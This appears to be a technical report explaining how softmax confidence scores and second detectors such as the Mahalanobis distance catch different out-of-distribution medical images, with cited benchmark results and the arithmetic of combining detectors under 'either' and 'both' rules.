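# Combining confidence scores with second detectors to flag out-of-distribution medical images

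## What do a confidence score and a second detector each measure?

A medical image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of diagnoses. It usually cannot decline to answer, so a classifier that labels moles "benign" or "malignant" will also give one of those labels to a photograph of a kitchen, sometimes with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection methods identify images unlike the ones the network learned from, so that a person can check them before anyone acts on the answer.

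Nearly all of these methods reduce each image to one number and flag the image if that number falls on the wrong side of a threshold. They differ in where the number comes from. A confidence score comes from the probabilities the classifier assigns to the diagnoses. A second detector is any other score used alongside it, taken from the classifier's internal features or from a separate model. Whether the two scores together catch more out-of-distribution images than either alone depends first on what each one measures.

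In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained a classifier to separate ordinary moles from other skin lesions, using dermatology images with no ruler in view. They then tested it on 250 images from the same collection in which a ruler lay beside the lesion. These lesions were still of kinds the classifier was trained on, and only the ruler was new. *MARVEL* (2026) includes a test in which a skin-cancer classifier receives a photograph of a diabetic foot. The body part is wrong and the condition is not one of the classifier's classes, so no answer it can give is correct.

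### Unfamiliar images, near and far

An in-distribution (ID) image is of the kind the model was trained on. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image differs from the training data in content, equipment, artefacts or patient group. In a covariate shift, the distribution of images, $p(x)$, changes, but the probability of each label given an image, $p(y|x)$, does not. The images look different, but the diagnoses mean the same thing. In a semantic shift, classes appear that were absent from training. The ruler is a covariate shift, and the foot is both.

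Not everyone counts the ruler as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025), a general computer-vision paper, reserves the term for new classes and treats images with a changed appearance as ID, because a classifier ought to cope with them. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), which brings together 14 datasets from histology, endoscopy and brain imaging, argues that when medical training data is scarce, detecting a changed scanner can be more useful than hoping the network generalises to it. It labels such images "covariate-shifted in-distribution" but still tests whether detectors can find them. The strict definition also fits some cases poorly. A CT scan of a brain carries the same diagnosis as an MRI scan of the same brain, so under that definition it is only a covariate shift, but an MRI classifier should not be trusted on it, and *OpenMIBOOD* classes it as OOD. The medical usage seems more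 sensible here, so the ruler and the foot both count as OOD from now on.

In this report, near-OOD images look much like the training data and far-OOD images look plainly different, but papers draw the line in different places. Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection*, call an image far-OOD when it shows the wrong organ or comes from the wrong type of scanner, and near-OOD when it is the right kind of image with an artefact or corruption. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, use near-OOD for classes held out of the same dataset. *MARVEL* puts diabetic foot images in the second of two near-OOD grades and reserves "far" for everyday photographs. A near-OOD result from one paper may therefore have no equivalent in another. There is also no natural boundary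 between the categories. When Graham and colleagues flipped head scans left to right, their detector could barely distinguish the flipped scans from the originals, because heads are nearly symmetrical.

### Scores from the classifier's output

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ raw numbers, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

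$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The simplest confidence score is the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i \, p_i(x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the confidence score as a baseline but acknowledged that it is unreliable as a literal probability. When they gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They claimed instead that the score was useful for ranking, because strange images tended to score lower than familiar ones even when both scored high.

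Entropy uses the whole list of probabilities instead of the largest:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i(x) \log p_i(x)$$

The entropy of the predicted probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches $\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely, so an image with high entropy is suspect. With only two classes, as in many medical classifiers, entropy depends only on the larger probability and ranks images exactly as the softmax score does.

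Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, went back a step, to the logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is a constant, 1 in what follows, and high energy marks a suspect image. Consider two images with logits (9, 5) and (5, 1). Softmax looks only at the gap between logits, so both images get a top probability of 0.982. Their energies are about −9.02 and −5.02. The second image produced a weaker response overall, and softmax threw that fact away. In symbols, with $T = 1$,

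$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = E(x) + \max_i f_i(x),$$

so the softmax score is the energy with the largest logit added back, which cancels much of the signal. Liu and colleagues give a real pair, a familiar image and a foreign one with softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

On everyday photographs, the energy detector outperformed softmax. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution (ID) images, softmax wrongly accepted 51% of out-of-distribution (OOD) images on average, and energy 33%. Energy did not keep this advantage on medical images in the benchmarks of Gutbrod and colleagues. The usual measure there is AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random OOD image as more unusual than a random ID image, where 50% is chance. On near-OOD medical images, softmax averaged 53.2% and energy 48.8%.

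Two techniques that need more computation try to improve the output itself. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on afterwards, runs the same image through many times and averages the results. An ensemble trains several networks separately and averages their results. Both techniques can also measure disagreement, which a single pass cannot. If half the networks are sure of "benign" and half are sure of "malignant", the average is an even split. The entropy of that average minus the average entropy of the separate answers (the mutual information) shows that the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks. The gains have mostly been small. On the ruler images, Anthony and Kamnitsas got an AUROC of 49.3% from plain softmax, 49.3% from 100 dropout passes and 49.9% from an ensemble. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and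 Uncertainty* (2021) collects older figures from outside medicine. One comparison gives 72.6%, 73.5% and 72.8% for the same three methods, and in another an ensemble gained nearly three points. Networks that learned from the same images can still be confidently wrong together. All of these methods use the output layer, so this report counts them as confidence scores.

### Distance from the training images

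*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Mahalanobis score, the best-known second detector that needs no extra network. The score measures how far an image lies from the training images in the classifier's internal representation, and it doesn't use the classifier's output probabilities.

1. Extract features. Run every training image through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer. Where the layer produces a stack of small maps, average each map, which leaves one vector $z(x)$ per image.

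2. Fit the classes. For each class $c$ with $N_c$ training images, compute the mean vector $\mu_c$. Then compute how the vectors spread around their own class means, pooled over all $N$ images:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (z(x_i)-\mu_c)(z(x_i)-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

3. Measure the new image against each class:

$$d_c(x) = (z(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \hat\Sigma^{-1}\, (z(x)-\mu_c)$$

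4. Keep the smallest distance, $\min_c d_c(x)$. If even the nearest class is far away, flag the image.

The covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ sets the scale of distance in each direction. Suppose there are two features, and within a class the first has variance 4 and the second 0.25. An image 2 units from the mean along the first feature has $d = 4/4 = 1$, while an image 2 units away along the second has $d = 4/0.25 = 16$. Both are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the second has a much larger Mahalanobis distance because training images hardly vary in that direction.

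Lee and colleagues use one "tied" covariance for all classes, while Anthony and Kamnitsas fit one per class. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the tied covariance is a weighted average of the class covariances, not the covariance of the whole dataset. The whole-dataset covariance would count the gap between the benign and malignant clusters as ordinary spread, so an image between them would look less unusual than it should. Per-class covariances are a problem for rare diseases, because a class with fewer images than features has a covariance matrix with no inverse.

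What the score measures also depends on the layer. Early layers respond to edges and colours and later ones to features the diagnosis needs, which is why Anthony and Kamnitsas chose an early layer to detect rulers. Lee and colleagues combined several layers and added a little calculated noise to each test image. In one of their tests, on everyday images, with 95% of familiar images accepted, softmax caught 32% of foreign images, the Mahalanobis score alone caught 55%, and the version with both additions caught 96%. Much of the method's reputation therefore depends on the additions. The layer weights came from a regression on validation data. Gutbrod and colleagues describe that data as including OOD examples, which a hospital may not have.

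### Detectors outside the classifier

Other second detectors are separate models trained on the same images, and they leave the classifier unchanged. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 methods, including five of this kind, in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*.

A reconstruction detector learns to rebuild training images and flags an image that it rebuilds badly. The current version uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image, removes it again and compares the result with the original. Its weakness is that a good enough model may rebuild the abnormality too. Abdi and colleagues don't rebuild the image. Instead, they add noise in five steps and measure how the image's path towards pure noise bends. This took 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 940 for the reconstruction model they tested it against.

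A density detector estimates how probable an image is under the training distribution. For 3D head scans, Graham and colleagues first compress each scan into a sequence of 1,573 codes from a vocabulary of 256, then train a transformer (the architecture behind language models) to predict each code from those before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the scan's likelihood. All 687 training scans contained a brain bleed because the detector was meant to protect a network that outlines bleeds. "In-distribution" means resembling that network's training set, which had no healthy scans. The detector perfectly separated ordinary head CT scans from all ten sets of other scans, which ranged from CT of the colon to MRI of the head. However, density models have sometimes given out-of-distribution images a higher likelihood than in-distribution ones.

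A one-class model, such as Deep SVDD, maps all training images close to a single point and scores a new image by its distance from that point. It needs no diagnostic labels.

In *DIsoN*, Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025) describe a medical detector that fits none of these families neatly. For each new image, they train a network to tell that image apart from the training images, and count how many rounds of training this takes. A chest X-ray with a pacemaker should separate quickly from thousands without one, while an ordinary X-ray should take longer. Training stops when the network has recognised the new image five times in a row and labels at least 85% of the training images correctly. The hospital and the developer exchange only network parameters, so no images leave either site. Each image takes 40 seconds to 4 minutes. The network starts from the classifier's own weights, so the detector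 is less independent of the classifier than it first appears.

### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

To flag images using any of these scores, someone must pick a threshold. An OOD image that the detector doesn't flag is a miss, and an ID image that it flags is a false alarm. Suppose a detector gives 20 ID images strangeness scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five OOD images scores of 6.5, 14.5, 17.5, 19.5 and 25.

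| Flag every image scoring above | False alarms (of 20 ID) | Misses (of 5 OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 (5%) | 3 (60%) |
| 16 | 4 (20%) | 2 (40%) |
| 6 | 14 (70%) | 0 |

FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. The top row shows that threshold, so FPR95 is 60%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one OOD image and one ID image in which the OOD image scores higher. Here that is 6 + 14 + 17 + 19 + 20 = 76 of 100 pairs, so AUROC is 76%.

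AUROC and FPR95 can diverge. If four of the OOD images had scored between 15 and 16 and the fifth between 16 and 17, AUROC would still be 76%, but FPR95 would be 100% because no OOD image would exceed the threshold of 19. Similarly, in Wagner and colleagues' pacemaker test, softmax had a better AUROC than the Mahalanobis score (63.4% versus 55.5%) but a worse FPR95 (100% versus 90%). Their own detector had an AUROC of 83.9% and an FPR95 of 60.5%. The softmax FPR95 is also exactly 100% on their skin and ultrasound images, which may be partly due to how the calculation treats tied scores, so those values deserve some caution.

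Neither number reflects how rare OOD images are. If 10 images in 1,000 are OOD, the top-row threshold catches 4 of them and raises about 50 false alarms.

Papers disagree about which class is "positive". Lee and colleagues and Liu and colleagues treat ID as positive, so their "false positive" is a miss, meaning an OOD image that got through. If OOD is positive, a "false positive" is a false alarm, meaning an ID image that was flagged. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged, provided the sign of the score flips too, but changes the area under the precision-recall curve, another common measure. Swapping the classes can also change FPR95. In the example above, a reader who took OOD as positive would set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD images, which here means all five, and would report the 70% of ID images flagged instead of the 60% of OOD images missed.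 Gutbrod and colleagues declare OOD positive but define their FPR at the point where 95% of ID images pass. Here, "miss" and "false alarm" always have the meanings given above, and FPR95 is always a miss rate.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

OOD detection separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, while failure detection separates the classifier's wrong answers from its right ones, whatever caused the error. Hendrycks and Gimpel already posed these as two problems, although they used one score for both. The diabetic foot is both unfamiliar and certain to be misclassified, since every available answer is wrong. A ruler also makes an image unfamiliar, but the classifier may still diagnose the lesion correctly. It may also get an ordinary image wrong because the lesion is hard to diagnose.

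A detector can be good at finding unfamiliar images but poor at finding wrong diagnoses. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested detectors on breast ultrasound scans, with text annotations as the unfamiliar element. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 77.1% for finding annotated scans and 52.7% for finding wrong diagnoses, while softmax scored 55.8% and 66.3%. How easily a detector flags an image is also a rough guide at best to how much the unfamiliar element reduces accuracy. Anthony and colleagues compared ink marks of several colours on skin images and found only a weak correlation (0.39) between loss of accuracy and ease of detection, though the estimate is imprecise because they tested so few colours. Purple ink reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9.

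A failure-detection score also doesn't show when a classifier is right for the wrong reason. Anthony and Kamnitsas edited the rulers and annotations out of their test images and reran the classifier, and some correct diagnoses became wrong. The classifier had been right on those images only because of the artefact. A detector that accepts the original images is scored as correct for failure detection, but each one counts as a miss for OOD detection.

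## Why does one kind of score miss images that another catches?

A confidence score catches an unfamiliar image only if whatever is unfamiliar about it makes the classifier less sure, while a distance score catches the image only if it moves the features in a direction in which training images rarely vary. An image can meet only one of these conditions. In Anthony and Kamnitsas's ruler and annotation experiments, the artefacts shifted the features but on average had little effect on the classifier's confidence.

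### Rulers and annotations

Anthony and Kamnitsas sorted two public image collections by hand, separating images with one kind of artefact from those without it. The skin collection had 1,403 images without a ruler and 250 with one. The ultrasound collection had 552 breast scans without text annotations and 228 with them. Neither artefact helps with the diagnosis. They trained the classifiers on 90% of the artefact-free images and used the remaining 10% as the ID test set. They trained two network designs, ResNet18 and VGG16, five times each from different random seeds, and tried 16 detection methods on them. Twelve were confidence scores, and the other four were feature scores, meaning second detectors that use the outputs of the classifier's hidden layers.

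They also made a copy of each of the 478 OOD images with the artefact removed. They outlined the ruler or text pixel by pixel, covered it with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and smoothed the edges. A generative model would have been quicker, but it might have added something new or changed the correct diagnosis. Comparing the classifier's answers on the original and the edited copy gives an estimate of the artefact's effect.

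The table gives AUROC (%) for finding images with the artefact (OOD) and for finding wrong diagnoses (failure).

| Network | Score | Rulers: OOD | Rulers: failure | Annotations: OOD | Annotations: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Softmax | 49.3 | 64.0 | 55.8 | 66.3 |
| ResNet18 | Mahalanobis | 76.9 | 62.1 | 77.1 | 52.7 |
| VGG16 | Softmax | 51.9 | 62.0 | 52.4 | 62.4 |
| VGG16 | Mahalanobis | 72.5 | 57.8 | 72.5 | 52.2 |

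The Mahalanobis score was well ahead at finding both artefacts with both networks, and softmax was ahead every time at finding wrong diagnoses.

Most of the other methods followed the same pattern. In all four tests, the best OOD detector was a variant of the Mahalanobis score that combines distances from several layers, with AUROCs between 73.8% and 80.7%, and the best failure detector was a confidence score. Three confidence scores with adjustable settings did better on rulers than plain softmax, reaching 64.6% to 68.5% with ResNet18, but Anthony and Kamnitsas tuned those settings on OOD images and present the results as an upper bound. Some feature scores were weak. One that compares correlations between features (GRAM) reached only 53.6% on rulers with ResNet18, and a relative version of the Mahalanobis score reached 52.7% on annotations with VGG16, about the same as softmax.

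The ID test sets are small, at about 140 skin images and 55 ultrasound scans. A standard formula for sampling error gives an uncertainty of roughly six to eight points either way for an AUROC from 55 ID and 228 OOD images. The 21-point gap between the two scores on annotations with ResNet18 is far too large to be noise, but the 1.9-point gap in failure detection on the skin images could easily be.

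Each collection also contains only one kind of artefact, and Anthony and Kamnitsas picked the layer for the Mahalanobis score with rulers in mind, which nobody could do for an artefact they didn't expect.

### How an artefact can raise confidence

In some images, the classifier was about as confident with the ruler in view as it was on ordinary images, even though its diagnosis, right or wrong, depended on the ruler. The edited copies therefore provide counterexamples to the usual argument for confidence scores, which is that an unfamiliar image should make the classifier less confident in any one diagnosis.

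Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest that the classifier may have learned to associate a certain pattern of intensities with one diagnosis, and that the artefact may happen to resemble that pattern. For example, if dark, sharp-edged streaks were more common in malignant lesions, ruler markings could add to the evidence for "malignant".

The other reason is that most image classifiers use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. This makes the network a patchwork of linear functions. As an image moves away from the training data in a given direction, it eventually stays within one patch, and the gaps between the logits then usually grow in proportion to the distance. Softmax turns a growing gap into a probability approaching 1, so a sufficiently strange image can get a more confident answer than any training image.

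Gutbrod and colleagues trained a classifier to name the instrument in videos of gallbladder operations, then tested it on frames from kidney operations on pigs, in which a robot held the instruments. Among frames the classifier labeled "grasper", the average softmax probability was 79% for the gallbladder frames and 94% for the robot frames. The robot's instruments apparently looked more like graspers than like any other listed class, and softmax has to divide all of the probability among the listed classes. On the robot frames, scores that used only the classifier's output had an average AUROC of 33.7%. They usually ranked the robot frames as more familiar than the gallbladder frames, and changing the threshold doesn't change that ranking.

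### Why distance says little about correctness

An invented example shows why the two scores miss different images. Suppose a skin classifier uses two features. The first has a mean of −2 in benign lesions and +2 in malignant ones. The second has a mean of 0 in both, so it doesn't help with diagnosis. Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The two classes are equally common.

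With normally distributed features, the best possible classifier's log-odds for "malignant" are 4 times the first feature, and it does not use the second. The Mahalanobis distance $d$ weights both features equally. A threshold near $d = 6$ would flag about 5% of training images.

| Image | Features | Distance $d$ | Largest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lesion, hard to diagnose | (0, 0) | 4 | 0.5000 |
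| Malignant lesion with a ruler | (2, 5) | 25 | 0.9997 |
| Benign lesion, artefact pushes it past the malignant class | (5, 0) | 9 | 1.0000 |
| Benign lesion, artefact pushes it into the malignant class | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.9997 |

The classifier is about evenly split on the first image, but the distance score accepts it because many training images lie equally far out. The distance score flags the second image although the diagnosis is almost certainly right. In the third, the artefact has made the classifier wrong and extremely confident, and only the distance score catches it. Neither score catches the fourth, because the artefact has made a benign lesion look like a typical malignant one.

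Real networks have hundreds of features and their classes form less tidy clusters, but the basic problem is the same. Distance from the training images counts every unusual feature, including those irrelevant to the diagnosis, and it doesn't measure how close an image lies to the boundary between diagnoses. Anthony and Kamnitsas report that distance predicted accuracy poorly at every layer where they measured it, although they don't include those results.

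### Two filters in sequence

If softmax mainly catches wrong answers and the Mahalanobis score mainly catches unfamiliar images, it makes sense to use both. Anthony and Kamnitsas tried this with the VGG16 classifiers. They set a threshold for each score on the ID test images, discarded the predictions that fell on the wrong side, and examined the rest.

The softmax filter alone made the remaining predictions more accurate, but it barely reduced the proportion of OOD images among them. It also raised the share of OOD predictions that were correct only because of the artefact. Accuracy alone would overstate the filter's success, because those predictions could become wrong if the artefact changed.

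The Mahalanobis filter alone removed more of the out-of-distribution images, but the predictions that passed it could be less accurate than the unfiltered ones, even on in-distribution images.

With the Mahalanobis filter first and the softmax filter second, the remaining predictions were more accurate and fewer of them depended on the artefact. However, the two filters together dismissed more predictions than either did alone. The text of the paper gives no percentages for the remaining accuracy or the extra dismissals.

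It is also unclear how strict the filters were. The paper sets each threshold at the "75 percentile" of the ID scores and removes images that score lower, since higher scores mean more familiar images. Taken literally, this removes 75% of the ID images. But the threshold's label, $\lambda_{\text{ID-75}}$, suggests that 75% of ID images pass, by analogy with FPR95.

The difference between the two readings matters with so few images. If both thresholds came from the full set of about 55 ultrasound scans, at most 14 scans would remain after both filters under the literal reading, and only three or four if the two scores were independent. Under the other reading, at least 27 would remain, and about 31 if the scores were independent. The second reading seems more likely, because accuracy measured on three or four scans would mean almost nothing, but the wording doesn't confirm it.

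On either reading, the comparison doesn't hold the number of false alarms fixed. The two filters together discard more ID images than one does, and a stricter softmax filter would also have made the remaining predictions more accurate. The experiment is good evidence that the two scores remove different images, but much weaker evidence that using both is better than using one with the same number of false alarms.

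### Other medical images

Earlier results were less favourable to feature scores. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Berger, Paschali and colleagues, 2021) tested chest X-ray classifiers on conditions outside their training classes. When a classifier trained to separate enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs was given images of fractures, softmax had an AUROC of 67.8% and the Mahalanobis score 58.0%. In a second test, with different training classes and with fractures or pneumonia as the new conditions, softmax had 45.8% and the Mahalanobis score 52.6%. The Mahalanobis score was the best single-network method on the paper's everyday images, at 98.4%.

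When Berger and colleagues plotted the features from the first test, the fracture images overlapped heavily with the training classes. A network that learned features of hearts and lungs is unlikely to represent a broken rib, and a distance score can't use information missing from the features.

ODIN scored highest in both X-ray tests, with 84.1% and 86.2%. It is a confidence score that first alters the image slightly to raise the classifier's confidence, on the assumption that confidence will rise more for familiar images. It didn't keep that lead on rulers with VGG16, where Anthony and Kamnitsas got only 52.0% from it even after tuning.

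The benchmarks of Gutbrod and colleagues are a much broader test, with three classifiers. One finds dividing cells in tissue samples, one names surgical instruments, and one separates Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition on brain MRI. All 24 detection methods work on a trained classifier without retraining it. Six use only its features, nine use only its output, and nine use both.

Six of the seven top-ranked scores for near-OOD images were feature scores, and plain softmax ranked 17th. On brain scans, feature scores averaged an AUROC of 92.1%, compared with 52.1% for output scores. The averages on surgical images were 70.7% for feature scores and 49.5% for output scores, and on tissue they were 66.1% and 55.8%.

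The multi-layer Mahalanobis score had the highest average, 96.1%, but the validation images used to set its layer weights included the same kinds of OOD image as the test. Gutbrod and colleagues mark its result as potentially misleading. Without it, the other five feature scores average 90.6% on brain scans, 65.4% on surgical images and 60.9% on tissue. Feature methods still score higher, but their advantage on tissue shrinks to about five points.

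There were exceptions among the surgical images too. On near-OOD images, a nearest-neighbour feature score reached 55.4%, while the best output score reached 66.0%. On far-OOD images, which came from bowel examinations and cataract surgery, ODIN reached 71.8%. The single-layer Mahalanobis score, which measures distance, reached only 51.5%, little better than chance, even though these images look very different to a person.

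Combining features with the output didn't reliably help either. ViM, which adds an energy term to a feature score called Residual, came second overall with 80.7%, just ahead of Residual alone at 79.8%. On frames with moderate surgical smoke, the energy score had an AUROC of 23.7%, and ViM did noticeably worse than Residual. But over moderate and heavy smoke together, ViM scored 72.4% and Residual 57.1%.

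These benchmarks have many more OOD images than ID images, so their estimates of false alarms are fragile. The ID test sets contain 251 tissue crops, 427 surgical frames and 181 brain scans. All 427 frames come from a single operation, so a detector could do well on them and still raise many false alarms on another patient.

Gutbrod and colleagues also found that feature-based scores lose their advantage on everyday photographs, where output scores tend to do better. They suggest that features may form more compact clusters in medical imaging because the images vary less and the classifiers have fewer classes, but they haven't tested this explanation.

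### What feature scores miss

Judging by the tissue results, most of the multi-layer Mahalanobis score's success seems to come from detecting a change of equipment, which shows up in the edges and colours that early layers record. Five of the seven near-OOD tissue sets differed from the training images in scanner or staining as well as in tumour type, and the score had an AUROC of at least 98.9% on each. The other two came from the same institute, scanner and staining protocol as the training images and differed only in tumour type. On those, the AUROC was 71.5% and 73.8%. When only the scanner changed, it was 99.2%.

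Smoke caused a different problem. The surgical classifier had to recognise instruments, and a map of its attention suggests that it based its decisions mainly on the parts of the frame that contained them. Smoke elsewhere barely affected its features. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that a classifier for organs might have represented the same smoke more strongly.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) propose a more general explanation in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. They argue that training a network on images from a single domain compresses its features into the few directions that separate the classes, and suppresses those that would reveal a change of domain. Medical classifiers are often trained on such data, for example one type of scan of one organ. If the argument is right, a feature score taken from the classifier can miss some of the same changes the classifier misses.

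### When the colour of an artefact decides which score works

Anthony and colleagues studied blind spots more systematically in 2026 by comparing 40 methods, including 13 confidence scores and 17 feature scores. They counted any score that used the last hidden layer as a confidence score. They trained a skin classifier to separate malignant from benign lesions on 25,266 images without rulers, ink or colour charts. The OOD images contained ink or colour charts, and they sorted these images by whether the colour of the ink or chart was close to the average colour of a lesion.

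Surprisingly, artefacts that resembled a lesion were usually easier to detect than those that did not. When artefacts had other colours instead of lesion-like ones, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for feature scores and 1.5 points for confidence scores. Anthony and colleagues call this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

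For two of the three networks, the AUROCs (%) were as follows. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, a newer design than VGG16.

| Network | Score | Ink, lesion-like colour | Ink, other colours | Chart, lesion-like colour | Chart, other colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Softmax | 60.1 | 59.8 | 45.5 | 45.0 |
| VGG16 | Mahalanobis | 80.0 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 74.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | Softmax | 69.2 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 58.6 |
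| ViT-B/32 | Mahalanobis | 79.5 | 69.4 | 91.5 | 91.2 |

With VGG16, the Mahalanobis score beat softmax by 20 points on red ink but lost to it by 7 points on green, purple and black ink, even though the classifier and type of artefact were the same. With ViT-B/32, the two scores were about level on ink. On colour charts, the Mahalanobis score was far ahead with both networks, and colour made little difference.

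The contrast is even sharper for ResNet18, the third network, when both scores accept 80% of ID images and so have the same false-alarm rate. Softmax missed 52.3% of the images with green, purple or black ink, and the Mahalanobis score missed 63.6%. On colour charts whose colours were unlike a lesion's, softmax missed 74.8% and the Mahalanobis score missed 1.4%, so no general ranking of the two scores could predict both results.

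The proposed explanation is that the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis formula gives little weight to shifts in directions where training images already vary a lot. In one ResNet18 layer, Anthony and colleagues found that the feature directions most sensitive to the artefact's colour also tended to have high variance, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The formula may therefore discount the shift that makes black ink unusual. When they removed the five most colour-sensitive directions, the gap between colours narrowed for several feature scores, but not all.

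A chest X-ray experiment supports the idea that the classifier's task matters. Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis score was 6.3 points better at detecting bright squares than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, dark squares became easier to detect, by 4.3 points.

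Two feature scores, NAC and NuSA, showed little of this effect, although NAC was poor at finding any artefact. According to the paper, a diffusion model that compares each image with its reconstruction pixel by pixel was the only one of the 40 methods with no drop across the skin tests. It is separate from the classifier, so it doesn't inherit lesion-focused features, but this can't fully explain the result because other separate detectors had large drops.

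The evidence from red ink is also weak, since only 22 images contained red ink and no other colour. The evidence from colour charts is stronger because Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts to check that colour itself was responsible, and most methods still detected charts with lesion-like colours more easily.

The reported scores are also optimistic because Anthony and colleagues kept the best setting for each type of artefact. They could choose from 66 layers in ResNet18 for the Mahalanobis score, while softmax had no settings to choose. A hospital would have to choose one layer before it knew what the artefact would be, and at some layers red ink was no easier to find than purple or black.

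## What happens to misses and false alarms when two detectors are joined?

A confidence score and a second detector will sometimes disagree about an image, so anyone who uses both needs a rule for when to flag it. Every such rule trades misses against false alarms, and the pair can do worse than one detector alone.

### Either, both, or one after the other

The "either" rule flags an image if at least one detector's score crosses its threshold, and the "both" rule flags it only if both scores cross their thresholds. Medical statisticians call these rules "believe the positive" and "believe the negative", as Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*.

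A third option is the sequential rule, which runs the second detector only on images that the first one accepted. The second detector therefore skips only images that the first has flagged, which "either" would flag regardless of the second detector's result. The sequential rule gives the same flags as "either", with the same misses and false alarms, and saves only computation.

Skipping the second detector on images the first has already flagged saves little computation. If nearly all images are ID and the first detector flags 5% of them, the second still has to run on about 95%. The order affects the computing time but not which images are flagged, so the faster detector should go first. A softmax score takes almost no time to compute once the classifier has run, whereas the detector of Wagner and colleagues takes at least 40 seconds per image. A fast separate detector can also run before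 the classifier. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes external-eye photographs and even chest X-rays entering a workflow meant for photographs of the back of the eye. Filtering those out first avoids running the classifier on them. *SABRE* (2026) chooses which detectors to run for each image, one at a time, within a budget.

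In medicine, "sequential" often refers instead to the serial testing that Fanshawe and colleagues describe, in which only patients with a positive first test get the second, and a positive diagnosis requires both tests to be positive. This "both" rule saves far more work because the second test runs on only the 5% or so that the first one flagged.

Another medical design uses the second test only when the first result is indeterminate. This would work poorly here because some OOD images get very high confidence scores. The robotic surgery frames in the last section had a higher average softmax probability than the ordinary frames, so many of them would never have reached the second detector.

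### Counting the joint errors

Suppose the first detector misses 40% of OOD images and the second misses 30%, and each raises false alarms on 5% of ID images. "Either" misses an OOD image only when both detectors miss it. "Both" misses it when at least one does. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates and $J$ is the share of OOD images that both detectors miss, then

$$\text{misses under either} = J, \qquad \text{misses under both} = m_1 + m_2 - J.$$

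False alarms work the other way round. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the false-alarm rates and $B$ is the share of ID images on which both detectors fire, then

$$\text{false alarms under either} = a_1 + a_2 - B, \qquad \text{false alarms under both} = B.$$

The individual error rates don't determine $J$, the probability that both detectors miss an OOD image, or $B$, the probability that both falsely flag an ID image. The usual shortcut is to assume independence: among OOD images, a miss by one detector doesn't change the probability that the other misses, and likewise for false alarms among ID images. Then $J = 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$ and $B = 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$.

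| Rule | Misses if independent | Possible misses | False alarms if independent | Possible false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 12% | 0–30% | 9.75% | 5–10% |
| Both | 58% | 40–70% | 0.25% | 0–5% |

These ranges hold however the detectors are related. Joint misses can't exceed 30%, because the second detector misses only 30%. They can be zero, because 40% and 30% add up to less than 100%, so the two sets of misses needn't overlap. False alarms under "either" range from 5%, when both detectors fire on the same ID images, to 10%, when they never fire on the same one. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives two of these limits for medical tests and credits them to Pepe. False positives under "either" can't exceed the sum of the two rates, and sensitivity under "both" can't fall below the sum of the two sensitivities minus 1.

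Sometimes the limits alone are enough to judge a pair. In Anthony and colleagues' ResNet18 results, where each score flagged 20% of ID images, the Mahalanobis score missed only 1.4% of the unusually coloured charts. Adding softmax could have caught at most that 1.4%, but could have raised false alarms from 20% to as much as 40%. On green, purple and black ink, the two scores missed 52.3% and 63.6%. Joint misses could lie anywhere from 15.9% to 52.3%, so joining the scores might reduce misses greatly or not at all.

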